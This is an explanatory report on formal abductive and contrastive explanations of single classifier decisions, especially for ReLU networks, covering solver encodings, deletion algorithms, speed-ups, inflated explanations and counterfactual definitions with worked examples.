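# Abductive and contrastive explanations of single neural network decisions

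## Classifiers, decisions and the two questions asked of them

Formal explanation of classifier decisions is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that studies why trained programs decide as they do. It deals with one decision at a time, such as the refusal of a loan application or the label on a photograph. An explanation is a set of input features for which a computer can prove either that their values were enough for the decision or that changing them could overturn it. The work began around 2018 and now covers decision trees, rule lists, Bayesian networks and neural networks.

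A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one class from a finite list. The input consists of features, each a variable with its own range of possible values, such as the brightness of a pixel or an applicant's answer to a yes-or-no question. An instance is a particular input together with the class the classifier gives it. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) uses these definitions for every kind of classifier. They do not specify how the function works inside or whether its decision is right. The reason for a diagnosis concerns the function rather than the patient, so a mistaken diagnosis has a reason just as a correct one does.

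A neural network computes the class of an input in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds them up with a constant and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. A small example from Marques-Silva has two binary inputs and one unit, which computes max(x1 + x2 − 0.5, 0). The class is 1 if the result is above zero, which happens when at least one input is 1, so this network computes "x1 or x2".

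For any instance given to such a network, we can ask which input values were enough for the decision, whatever the others might have been, and which would have to change to alter it. Marques-Silva calls these the "Why?" and "Why not?" questions. An abductive explanation is a set of features that answers "Why?" with no unnecessary features, and a contrastive explanation is a set that answers "Why not?", also with no unnecessary features.

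Answering the "Why?" question requires a verifier, because there are too many inputs to test one by one. Even if every pixel of a 28-by-28 image could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 images to test, and real-valued features have infinitely many values. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a claim about the output. It may prove the claim for every input in the region, return a counterexample (an input in the region for which the claim fails), or run out of time before doing either.

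One way to build a verifier is to translate the network for a general-purpose solver, a program that decides whether a list of constraints has a solution. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) takes this approach, turning each ReLU unit into a few linear constraints and a binary switch. In one switch position, the unit's total is at most zero and its output is zero; in the other, the output equals the total. The solver looks for an input in the region, and a setting of all the switches, that produce a different class. Such an input is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the claim holds. The best verifiers of 2026 mostly calculate upper and lower bounds for the units instead, layer by layer, and split the problem into smaller cases wherever the bounds are too loose to decide.

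A verifier's proof is reliable only if the verifier works correctly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 claims in the main track, found counterexamples to 1,182 others, and gave one answer that was wrong or lacked its counterexample. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94 such answers, and eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one. Many verification algorithms also reason about exact real numbers while the network itself runs on rounded ones, so the network may classify an input very close to the boundary between two classes differently than the verifier predicts. One benchmark in the competition checks the tools for bugs, using a hundred random logical formulas, each built into a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The designer knows the right answer for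 every formula in advance, so a wrong answer reveals a bug.

### The two-pair example

A much smaller formula, built into a network in the same spirit, gives an example that one can check by hand. The network has four inputs, a1, b1, a2 and b2, each anywhere between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units, one for each pair:

h1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − a1 − b1)

h2 = 1 − ReLU(1 − a2 − b2)

The decision is 1 if h1 + h2 is at least 1.5, and 0 otherwise.

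Each hidden value is simply the sum of its pair, capped at 1. If both inputs of a pair are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the hidden value is 0. If either input is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the hidden value is 1. On binary inputs h1 + h2 can therefore be 0, 1 or 2, and only 2 reaches the threshold. The network computes "(a1 or b1) and (a2 or b2)": at least one input of each pair must be on. (Between 0 and 1 it is a little more lenient. With a1 and b1 both at 0.3 and the second pair on, the total is 1.6 and the decision is still 1.)

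When all four inputs are 1, the total is 2 and the decision is 1. We can test whether some of these inputs were enough for that decision by holding them at 1, letting the others vary over [0, 1], and finding the lowest possible total.

| Held at 1 | Free | Lowest h1 + h2 | Decision guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | a1, b1, a2, b2 | 0 | no |
| a1 | b1, a2, b2 | 1 | no |
| a1, b1 | a2, b2 | 1 | no |
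| a1, a2 | b1, b2 | 2 | yes |
| a1, b1, a2 | b2 | 2 | yes, but a1 or b1 is superfluous |

Fixing a1 and a2 at 1 guarantees the decision. When a1 is 1, 1 − a1 − b1 equals −b1, which is never positive, so the ReLU outputs 0 and h1 is 1 for any b1. The same argument applies to the second pair. For {a1, b1}, a verifier would return a counterexample such as a2 = b2 = 0, where the total is 1 and the decision is 0. By symmetry, the sets that guarantee the decision with no superfluous member are {a1, a2}, {a1, b2}, {b1, a2} and {b1, b2}, which each contain one input from each pair.

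The "Why not?" question is the reverse. It asks which inputs must be free, with the rest held at 1, for the decision to be able to change. Freeing a1 alone cannot change the decision, because b1 keeps h1 at 1. Freeing a1 and a2 cannot change it either, because b1 and b2 are still at 1. The decision can change only when a whole pair is free, so the answers are {a1, b1} and {a2, b2}. Freeing a pair does not guarantee a change. With the second pair held at 1, the decision changes only if the sum of a1 and b1 falls below 0.5.

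Most explanation methods in use instead score the importance of each feature. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on inputs near the instance, SHAP approximates Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, and saliency maps for neural networks typically rely on gradients. LIME and SHAP are popular with good reason because they can be run on any model, but producing these scores doesn't require proving anything about the classifier. Marques-Silva mentions an explanation of a refused loan that fitted an approved application equally well. Scores can also give importance to features that have no bearing on the decision. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), on networks whose units communicate in discrete spikes, proves that an abductive explanation never mentions an input without a connection to the hidden layer, and finds no such guarantee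 for SHAP. In the two-pair example, the four inputs play interchangeable parts, so an even-handed score must rate them equally. It would also rate them equally in a network that outputs 1 whenever any two of the four inputs are on, even though a1 and b1 are enough in that network but not in the two-pair network. The sets show which inputs can stand in for which, information that four equal scores leave out.

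### Subset-minimal and smallest

Of the sixteen possible sets of inputs in the two-pair example, nine guarantee the decision, but five of those nine contain at least one input that could be removed without losing the guarantee. The usual way to exclude such inputs is to require that the set be subset-minimal, meaning that no proper subset of it also guarantees the decision. A stricter requirement is that the set be smallest, meaning that no other set that guarantees the decision has fewer members. Every smallest set is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal set is not always smallest. In this example the two requirements select the same four sets, each with two members.

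*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) has an invented college-admission classifier that shows the difference between subset-minimal and smallest explanations. Its four features are whether an applicant has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and has good grades. It admits anyone whose estimated probability of admission is at least 0.5. For an applicant with all four, work experience and good grades are enough for admission, because the probability is 0.91 even with the other two features reversed. Work experience, a first application and the exam are also enough, because the probability without good grades is 0.56. Reversing any one of these three as well lowers it to 0.26 or less, so this set is subset-minimal even though it has three members. The first application, the exam and good grades form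 another subset-minimal set. All three sets legitimately explain why the applicant was admitted, but only the pair is a smallest explanation.

The smallest set of features is easier to read than a larger one, but finding it can take exponentially many solver queries, whereas finding a subset-minimal set takes at most one per feature. Ignatiev and colleagues measured both on small neural networks trained on tables of 9 to 32 features. For a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, the subset-minimal sets averaged 11.4 features and took 0.06 seconds each, while the smallest sets averaged 9.4 features and took 2.9 seconds. On three other datasets, the search for smallest sets did not finish all the samples within half an hour. They concluded that the advantage of the smallest sets was questionable, and the standard definitions require only subset-minimality. In this literature, "minimal" normally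 means subset-minimal, while "minimum" means smallest, as in *FAME* (2026).

### Where the names come from

Two teams arrived at the idea independently. Shih, Choi and Darwiche worked on Bayesian network classifiers, which they converted into decision diagrams, and called their sets prime-implicant explanations, or PI-explanations. A prime implicant of a Boolean function is a combination of values that forces the function to be true and would no longer do so if any value were dropped. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva applied the idea to neural networks and called the sets abductive explanations. Abduction, a term that goes back to the philosopher Charles Peirce, is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. Here the observation is the decision and the hypotheses are the feature values. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, then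 renamed the PI-explanation a "sufficient reason". Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, confirm that the three names mean the same thing. This report uses "abductive explanation" from here on.

A prime implicant explains a decision only if it is also true of the instance, as *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) states. The two-pair formula has four prime implicants. When all inputs are on, all four are true, so all are explanations. If b2 is switched off, the decision is still 1, but only {a1, a2} and {b1, a2} are still explanations.

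Ignatiev and colleagues compared their explanations with earlier ones using a case from the 2018 paper on Bayesian classifiers, the record of a Republican member of the US House of Representatives on sixteen key votes. The Bayesian classifier of Shih and colleagues had 30 abductive explanations for labelling this record Republican, the shortest containing nine votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data and obtained explanations of three to five votes. They called the result impressive and wondered whether neural networks generalise better. It seems safer to conclude only that the classifiers differ, since the record was the same in both papers. A proof that certain votes were enough for a classifier to label the record Republican applies only to that classifier and does not establish what makes someone a Republican.

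People who accept both questions still disagree about what makes a good answer. On the logical view, a reason must guarantee the decision for every possible input. On the local view, the guarantee need hold only near the instance, and on the probabilistic view, it may fail for a small share of inputs. On the contrastive view, a reason is what would have to change for the decision to be different. The causal view takes its definitions from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of causes and explanations. On the internal view, reasons refer to what the network computes between input and output, namely hidden features, concepts and components. The disputes are about which alternative inputs an explanation should cover, whether redundant evidence, as in the two-pair example, makes any single reason arbitrary, whether inputs and outputs alone are enough to determine what caused a decision, and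 how much computation and how long an explanation a guarantee requires.

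## The logical view: a reason must guarantee the decision for every input

If an explanation of a refused loan also fits an approved application, as in the case from Marques-Silva, it cannot be the whole reason for the refusal, because it leaves out whatever distinguished the two applications. Darwiche and Hirth formalize this by proving that if two instances share an abductive explanation, the classifier gives them the same class. This follows because the shared feature values guarantee that class wherever they occur.

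Darwiche, Marques-Silva, Ignatiev and their colleagues developed the logical view, whose core requirement is that a reason have no exceptions. This strict standard is useful in practice because a reader can apply a correct explanation to the next case. If an explanation has unlisted exceptions, the reader cannot tell whether the next case is one of them.

### How often heuristic explanations fail

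Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, trained a model to classify zoo animals using seven tiny decision trees, one for each class. Each tree tests one feature and gives its class a score, and the model picks the class with the highest score. The model classified a pit viper as a reptile. To explain this decision, they used Anchor, a 2018 program that samples inputs around an instance and looks for a short rule under which the class rarely changes. Anchor's rule was that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset also fits this rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

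An abductive explanation for the pit viper has six features: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. With these values, the six other classes all score between −0.0552 and −0.0537. The reptile tree tests only whether the animal is venomous, and even its lowest score, −0.0445, is higher. The model therefore predicts "reptile" for any animal with those six features.

Ignatiev and colleagues repeated the comparison on five larger datasets about income, loans, reoffending and credit. The models were boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, here fifty per class. For every distinct record, they generated explanations with Anchor and LIME and used a solver to search the whole input space for a counterexample to each. LIME requires a preset number of features, so they used the size of an abductive explanation for the same record.

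| Dataset | Records | Anchor fails | LIME fails | Features in Anchor's rule (mean) | Features in abductive explanation (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German (credit) | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

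Anchor did well on the lending data, where one or two features usually determine the decision, so a short rule can be correct. On the German credit data, guaranteeing the decision takes nine features on average, but Anchor named about two. LIME's failures came from choosing the wrong features, even though it had the right number of them.

These figures date from 2019 and concern trees, so they do not give an error rate for explanations of neural networks. An explanation also counts as a failure if it has even one counterexample, including a combination of values that no real applicant could have. Anchor is designed only to find rules under which the class rarely changes among inputs like the ones it samples, and a rule may meet that standard but fail this test. But the toad was a real record in the data, and a reader applying Anchor's rule would have misclassified it.

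### From prime implicants to abductive explanations

The formal definition comes from the logic of yes-or-no functions. A literal is a feature or its negation, and a term is a set of literals joined by "and". A term is an implicant of a function if the function is true for every input that satisfies the term. A prime implicant is an implicant that stops being one if any literal is removed.

One of Darwiche and Hirth's invented classifiers admits an applicant to college if she passed the entrance exam and meets at least one of three conditions: she has applied before, has good grades or has work experience. The function "admit" has three prime implicants, each of which pairs passing the exam with one of the conditions. The function "refuse" has two prime implicants, which are failing the exam and being a first-time applicant with poor grades and no work experience. We explain a refusal with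 the prime implicants of "refuse", so failing the exam is a complete explanation for anyone who failed it. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but has poor grades. Two of the three prime implicants of "admit" are true of him, and these are the abductive explanations of his admission.

Pixels and incomes are not yes-or-no features, so the general definition refers to values instead of literals. Let κ be the classifier, 𝔽 the set of all possible inputs, v the instance and c its class. Marques-Silva calls a set of features X a weak abductive explanation if

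∀x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) → κ(x) = c

The formula holds when every input that agrees with the instance on the features in X gets the same class as the instance. X is an abductive explanation if it satisfies the formula and no proper subset of X does.

For yes-or-no features, the two definitions are equivalent. The literals that are true of the instance for the features in a set X form a term. An input agrees with the instance on X exactly when it satisfies this term, so the formula holds exactly when the term is an implicant of "the class is c". Removing a feature from X drops one literal from the term, so X has no superfluous feature exactly when the term is a prime implicant. The term is also true of the instance, since each of its literals is.

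The formula depends on 𝔽. In the two-pair example, each input can take any value from 0 to 1, so a guarantee has to cover the whole range. Checking only the endpoints would give the same result here, because raising an input never lowers the total, so the worst case always has the free inputs at 0. In other networks, the worst case may lie in the middle of a range, or at a combination of values that could never occur, a problem discussed in a later section.

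### Finding one explanation by deletion

The standard algorithm, which Ignatiev and colleagues used in their 2018 paper, starts with all the features and tries to remove them one at a time. For each feature, a solver checks whether the remaining features still guarantee the class without it. If they do, the algorithm permanently removes the feature, and if the solver finds a counterexample, the algorithm keeps it.

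With all four inputs of the two-pair example at 1 and the order a1, b1, a2, b2, the algorithm runs as follows.

| Step | Feature tested | Still held at 1 | Lowest h1 + h2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 | b1, a2, b2 | 2 | remove a1 |
| 2 | b1 | a2, b2 | 1 | keep b1 |
| 3 | a2 | b1, b2 | 2 | remove a2 |
| 4 | b2 | b1 | 1 | keep b2 |

The threshold is 1.5, so a lowest total of 2 guarantees the decision and a lowest total of 1 does not. The result is {b1, b2}. In the reverse order, the algorithm removes b2, keeps a2, removes b1 and keeps a1, which gives {a1, a2}.

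The algorithm needs only one pass, with one test per feature. It kept b1 at step 2, when a2 was still in the set, and removed a2 at step 3, but it doesn't need to test b1 again. Fixing more features leaves fewer inputs to cover, so a set that guarantees the decision still does so after we add features to it. If b1 were superfluous at the end, {b2} would guarantee the decision by itself, and therefore so would {a2, b2}. But at step 2 the algorithm found a counterexample showing that {a2, b2} does not. For the same reason, to check that a given set is subset-minimal, we only need to try removing each member on its own and can ignore the other subsets.

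The order in which the algorithm tests pixels can visibly change the explanation of an image. Ignatiev and colleagues trained small networks to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3. When the algorithm tested pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, it dropped the top of the image from the explanation and kept the bottom. They conceded that this explanation was logically correct but gave a user no reasonable hint of why the network classified the image as a 1. Testing the pixels far from the centre first, or the dark ones first, gave explanations that they found more natural. None of the explanations for a 1 followed the shape of the digit, because a 1 often fits inside a 3 and the explanation must include some of the empty pixels around the stroke to rule out a 3.

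### The network as a list of constraints

Each test in the algorithm is one question to a solver, and the solver needs the whole network as constraints. Ignatiev and colleagues used an encoding by Fischetti and Jo. Take a ReLU unit whose weighted total is t. The encoding gives it two numbers that cannot be negative, y and s, and a switch z that is 0 or 1:

t = y − s

if z = 1, then y ≤ 0

if z = 0, then s ≤ 0

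Here y is the unit's output and s is how far the total falls below zero. The two rules produce the switch positions from the previous section, where 1 turns the unit off and 0 makes its output equal the total. Every constraint is linear once the switches are set. A problem like this, with linear constraints on some real and some whole-number variables, is a mixed-integer linear program.

In the two-pair network, let y1 and y2 be the outputs of the two ReLU units. Then h1 + h2 = 2 − y1 − y2, and the class is 0 when y1 + y2 is greater than 0.5. To carry out step 2 of the algorithm, the solver looks for numbers that satisfy all of the following:

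a2 = b2 = 1, with a1 and b1 between 0 and 1

1 − a1 − b1 = y1 − s1

1 − a2 − b2 = y2 − s2

y1 + y2 > 0.5

together with the two switch rules. The second unit has a total of −1, so y2 is 0. The first can reach y1 = 1 if a1 and b1 are both 0. That is a solution, hence a counterexample, and b1 stays. At step 3 the solver holds b1 and b2 at 1 instead. The first unit's total is now −a1. If its switch is at 1, y1 is 0. If its switch is at 0, y1 equals −a1, which can only be 0 because y1 is never negative. The same goes for y2. The sum cannot exceed 0.5, the constraints have no solution, and this is the proof that {b1, b2} guarantees the decision.

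In a network with one output per class, the last constraint requires some other class to score at least as high as the predicted one. Many networks convert their final scores into probabilities, but this never changes which score is highest, so the encoding omits this conversion. A satisfiability solver that supports linear arithmetic can also handle the same constraints. Ignatiev and colleagues tried both kinds of solver on the digit networks, which had a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units. The mixed-integer solver took about 53 seconds per explanation, while none of the satisfiability solvers explained any image within an hour.

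### Faster tests

Each hidden unit adds a switch, which doubles the number of settings that the solver may have to consider. In *Slice and Explain*, Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) report that the original algorithm took 10 seconds on a sample of records from a heart-disease dataset for a network with two hidden layers of 16 units, 70 seconds with three layers and 3,318 seconds with four.

Queiroz and colleagues address this by cutting a feature's range in half and testing each half separately. The guarantee holds for the whole range exactly when it holds for both halves, so testing can stop as soon as either half yields a counterexample. Narrower ranges also fix some switches in advance. In their example, a unit computes −x1 + 2x2, where x1 lies between 0.2 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.5. Its total ranges from −0.3 to 0.8, so the solver needs the switch. In the upper half of x2's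 range, from 0.35 to 0.5, the total never falls below 0, so the unit is always on and the solver no longer needs the switch. Cutting more features multiplies the number of pieces to test, so they cut only three features, chosen at random.

The second method tries to avoid calling the solver. Before each test, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, calculate a lower and an upper bound for every unit, layer by layer, from the ranges of its inputs. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the feature can be dropped from the explanation without a solver call. In step 1 of the two-pair example, only a1 is free. The first unit's total lies between −1 and 0 and the second's is −1, so both outputs are 0 and the decision is safe. In step 2, the first unit's total lies between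 −1 and 1, so the bounds are inconclusive and the solver is needed. The second unit is certainly off, however, so the solver has only one switch left to consider.

The bounds are safe but loose, because they are calculated as if each unit had its own copy of the inputs. In an example from Gomes and colleagues, one unit is highest when x2 is large and another when x2 is small. The bound for their sum is calculated as if x2 could be both at once, which gives 1.7, although the true maximum is 1.4.

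| Method | Dataset (features) | Network | Original algorithm | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing, three features | Heart disease (13) | 4 layers of 16 | 3,318 s | 1,974 s |
| Slicing, three features | Australian credit (14) | 4 layers of 16 | 6,156 s | 3,867 s |
| Slicing, three features | Hepatitis (19) | 4 layers of 16 | 463 s | 626 s |
| Bounds first | Digits (64) | 6 layers of 12 | 3,505 s | 376 s |
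| Bounds first | MNIST digits (784) | 6 layers of 8 | 9,171 s | 2,513 s |
| Bounds first | MNIST digits (784) | 4 layers of 8 | 1,456 s | 2,444 s |

The times are totals for samples of 180 Digits instances and 20 MNIST instances, so the slower MNIST network takes about two minutes per image with the new method. On small networks, both methods add more time than they save. Slicing made none of the five two-layer networks faster, and with four layers it still increased the time for two of the five datasets. Bound propagation gives the larger gains. On the six-layer MNIST network it cut the time inside the solver from 9,152 seconds to 0.13, so nearly all of the remaining 2,513 seconds went on calculating bounds and rewriting constraints. That work is ordinary arithmetic and could probably be programmed to run faster. However, the network has only 48 units across its six layers, and networks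 in practical use are far larger.

Both methods return the same sets as the original algorithm, so the explanations are no shorter. Neither paper reports how large the sets were, but the 2018 experiments of Ignatiev and colleagues give a rough idea. On their small tables, the average explanation contained about 60% of the features overall, ranging from 28.5% to 86.7% depending on the dataset. On the handwritten digits, it contained 64% of the pixels, or about 500.

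### Ranges instead of single values

An abductive explanation fixes each of its features at one exact value, which can make it narrower than it needs to be. If a patient's height of 1.825 metres is part of the reason for a diagnosis, a doctor will want to know whether 1.80 would have done as well. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, answer this by giving each feature j in the explanation a set of values Eⱼ that includes its actual value. The guarantee becomes

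∀x ∈ 𝔽: (xⱼ ∈ Eⱼ for every j in X) → κ(x) = c

and each Eⱼ must be as large as possible, so that adding any further value to it would break the guarantee.

Their example is a program that grades students. The final score is the higher of 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework and the mark for an optional project. All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 for the project scores 8 and gets a B. The quiz and project marks form an abductive explanation. With these two fixed, the student gets a B whatever the exam and homework marks are, because the project keeps the score from falling below 8 and perfect exam and homework marks would raise it only to 8.5.

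To inflate this explanation, the algorithm raises the quiz mark in steps of 0.2 and tests the guarantee each time. At 6.6, perfect marks in the exam and homework give 8.98, which is still a B. At 6.8 they give 9.04, an A. The quiz mark can also fall to 0, because the project alone secures the B. The project mark can then range from 7 to 8.8. Under the inflated explanation, anyone with at most 6.6 in the quiz and between 7 and 8.8 for the project gets a B, whatever their other marks. This covers far more students than "5 in the quiz and 8 for the project".

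Order matters here too, as the two-pair example shows. Suppose we lower b1 first in the explanation {b1, b2}. With b2 at 1 and the other inputs free, b1 can fall to 0.5 before the total drops below 1.5, but b2 must then stay at exactly 1. If we lower b2 first, b2 can range from 0.5 to 1 and b1 must stay at 1. A reader who saw only one of these results might wrongly think that the network is more sensitive to one pair than to the other.

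Izza and colleagues tested the method on random forests, in which many decision trees vote, for 38 datasets. They widened the values on all but three, and the average time per explanation was about 7 seconds. Trees are a favourable case because they compare each feature with a finite list of thresholds, so the algorithm has only finitely many intervals to try. A neural network has no such list, so the algorithm must search for the end of each range step by step, calling the solver again at each step.

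### The objection that the model may be wrong

A critic can accept every proof so far and still consider the work irrelevant, because the proofs concern only the classifier, and people affected by a decision care whether it was right.

This is true, but it is also a good reason to want the proofs, since they can reveal flaws in a model that checking individual decisions misses. Darwiche and Hirth give their college a second classifier that also admits applicants who passed the exam and come from a rich town. Susan passed the exam, has good grades and comes from a rich town. The classifier admits her, but her grades are enough that it would also admit her if she came from a poor town, so an inspector who changed only her home town would find nothing wrong.

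One of Susan's abductive explanations, however, is that she passed the exam and comes from a rich town. Because this explanation is subset-minimal, passing the exam is not enough by itself, so the classifier refuses some applicant who passed. That applicant cannot come from a rich town, since the explanation guarantees admission to everyone from a rich town who passed. If the applicant did come from a rich town and nothing else changed, the classifier would admit them. The classifier therefore treats two otherwise identical people differently because of where they come from, and we have proved this from a decision that was itself fair. The proof needs both the guarantee and the minimality, so a heuristic explanation that mentioned the exam and the rich town would raise a suspicion but not prove it.

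The objection is harder to answer when the explanation looks sensible. A classifier might admit students based on their exam results and grades, with a proof that no other input could have changed its decisions, and still choose students who later fail their courses. The college would have to check how its students did to find this out.

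## The contrastive view: a reason is what would have to change

An abductive explanation can prove that a loan applicant's income and debts were enough for the refusal without showing what she would have to change to be approved. On the contrastive view, a reason should show her this.

The case for this view begins with how people ask for explanations. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and concluded that people usually want to know why an event happened rather than some alternative, typically one they had expected. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling the event the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". The right answer depends on the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air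 conditioning, since the heat was a reason to do either.

A foil can also shorten the answer. If a program labels a picture as a beetle and someone asks why it isn't a spider, the answer only needs to mention the six legs. A complete account of the label would also have to cover the eyes, wings and stinger.

A European court ruling also supports the contrastive view. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes how an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation that would enable her to understand and challenge the decision, and that giving her the algorithm alone would not be enough. It suggested telling her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

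### One changed input is enough

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, gave the idea a formal definition. In the notation already used for abductive explanations, a set of features Y is a weak contrastive explanation if

∃x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i not in Y) and κ(x) ≠ c

The formula holds when at least one input agrees with the instance on every feature outside Y and gets a different class. Y is a contrastive explanation if it satisfies the formula and no proper subset of it does. Such an input is a witness for Y. (If the witness is almost indistinguishable from the instance, it is also an adversarial example.)

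The foil here is "any other class". To ask why the picture is a beetle and not a spider, we replace κ(x) ≠ c with κ(x) = spider. Lipton thought the unspecific foil was a poor default, because explaining why something happened rather than not happening requires all of its causes. A single contrastive explanation doesn't require them all, because it gives only one way to change the class. But the complete list of contrastive explanations determines every abductive explanation, because the abductive explanations are exactly the list's minimal hitting sets.

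A classifier with three binary features computes "(x1 and x2) or x3". For the input (1, 0, 0) the class is 0. Holding x2 and x3 at 0 guarantees this whatever x1 is, and neither is enough alone, so the only abductive explanation is {2, 3}. Changing x2 gives (1, 1, 0) and changing x3 gives (1, 0, 1), both of which have class 1. Changing x1 gives (0, 0, 0), which still has class 0. The contrastive explanations are therefore {2} and {3}. If class 0 is a refusal, the values of x2 and x3 were together enough for it, and the applicant could reverse it by changing either one.

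The same kind of solver can also find contrastive explanations. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that a set is contrastive in the weak sense exactly when the features outside it do not guarantee the class. Each counterexample in the deletion algorithm therefore also shows that a set is contrastive in this sense. In the two-pair example, when the solver set a1 and b1 to 0, it showed both that {a2, b2} does not guarantee the decision and that changing {a1, b1} can overturn it.

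The definition is weak because it requires only that there exists a change to the features that would alter the decision, so other changes to the same features may not. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives the example of a hypothetical lender that refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. The lender would accept her with two loans or none, but not with one. The number of loans is therefore a contrastive explanation, yet she could pay off two loans and still be refused. The paper scores each feature by the share of possible changes to it that achieve the desired result. The number of loans scores two thirds, while finding a guarantor scores 1.

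Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that some decisions would have no explanation if we required every change to the chosen features to flip the class. In their example, a program chooses an outing for a friend based on the weather and her hobby. It picks the beach when it is hot, the mountains when it is mild and she likes climbing or freezing and she likes skiing, and otherwise the cinema. On a freezing day it sends a friend who likes reading to the cinema, and no set of features is certain to alter that decision when changed. Changing the weather alters it if the day becomes hot but not if it becomes mild, and changing her hobby alters it if she likes skiing but not if she likes climbing. Changing both doesn't guarantee a different decision either, because the program also sends a skier to the cinema on a mild day.

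Amgoud and Cooper conclude that a contrastive explanation, which shows that some change to a set of features would alter the decision but doesn't specify the change, is in general "of no use to a human user". That seems too harsh, because a solver that proves such a change exists normally also returns an example, which we can show to the user. They also acknowledge that the criticism doesn't apply when every feature is binary. Each feature then has only one other value, and because the set is minimal, all of its features must change, so only one change to the set alters the decision.

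### All the nearest inputs

The statement "if you had owned a property, we would have accepted you" is a counterfactual conditional. The philosophers Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) proposed that such a statement is true if its second half holds in all the worlds closest to ours in which its first half holds. It is therefore stronger in one respect than a contrastive explanation, which covers only one of the nearest cases.

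Xinghan Liu and Emiliano Lorini apply this to classifiers in *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems*. Their worlds are inputs with binary features, and the distance between two inputs is the number of features on which they differ (the Hamming distance). They use a modal logic, which has operators for necessity and possibility. The formula [X]φ means that φ holds for every input that agrees with the actual one on the features in X, and ⟨X⟩φ means that φ holds for at least one such input. They use the first operator to express abductive explanations and the second for contrastive ones. The counterfactual "if φ, then ψ" is true when, of the inputs that satisfy φ, those closest to the actual input all satisfy ψ.

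Their example is Alice, who is employed, rents a flat in the city centre and applies for a loan. The lender accepts only applicants who are employed and are either male or property owners, so it refuses her. Either being male or owning a property would have reversed the decision, so there are two contrastive explanations, each with one feature. The counterfactual "if Alice were male or an owner, the lender would accept her" is also true, because the nearest inputs that satisfy its condition are Alice as a man and Alice as an owner, and the lender accepts both.

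Liu and Lorini prove that, for binary features, every contrastive explanation yields a true counterfactual. The converse fails when there are several features, because a true counterfactual can include changes that a contrastive explanation excludes as unnecessary. Suppose a classifier outputs 0 only when its two inputs, p and q, are both on. When both are on, it is true that the class would be different if both were off. But {p, q} is not a contrastive explanation, because switching off either input would be enough to change the class.

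Even the closest-world reading guarantees the class only for the nearest inputs that satisfy the condition. For "(x1 and x2) or x3" at (1, 0, 0), it is true that if x2 or x3 were 1, the class would be 1. The input (0, 1, 0) also satisfies that condition and has class 0, but it doesn't make the statement false because it is two changes away. A person who changes x2 to 1 but meanwhile loses x1 ends up at this input and still gets class 0.

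In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev and colleagues turn this reading into an explanation by listing every nearest input with a different class and joining them with "or". The list can be exponentially long, and with continuous features it can be infinite. In the two-pair example with all inputs on, every pair of values for a1 and b1 that sums to less than 0.5 gives another nearest input. The list also omits any contrastive explanation that has more features than the smallest one. If age is the only feature that can change the decision on its own, the list will leave out a pair of changes that the applicant could make.

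### Changed features, a witness and a support set

As an alternative, Ignatiev and colleagues propose the conjunctive counterfactual explanation. It has three parts: a subset-minimal set Y of features to change, a witness w that gives their new values, and a support set S of features that must keep their actual values. If the witness has class q, the guarantee is

∀x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = wᵢ for every i in Y, and xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S) → κ(x) = q

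All features outside Y and S are free. In the three-feature example, one such explanation changes x2 to 1, with x1 kept at 1 in the support set, and the class is then 1 whatever x3 is. Another changes x3 to 1 and needs no support, since that change alone makes the class 1.

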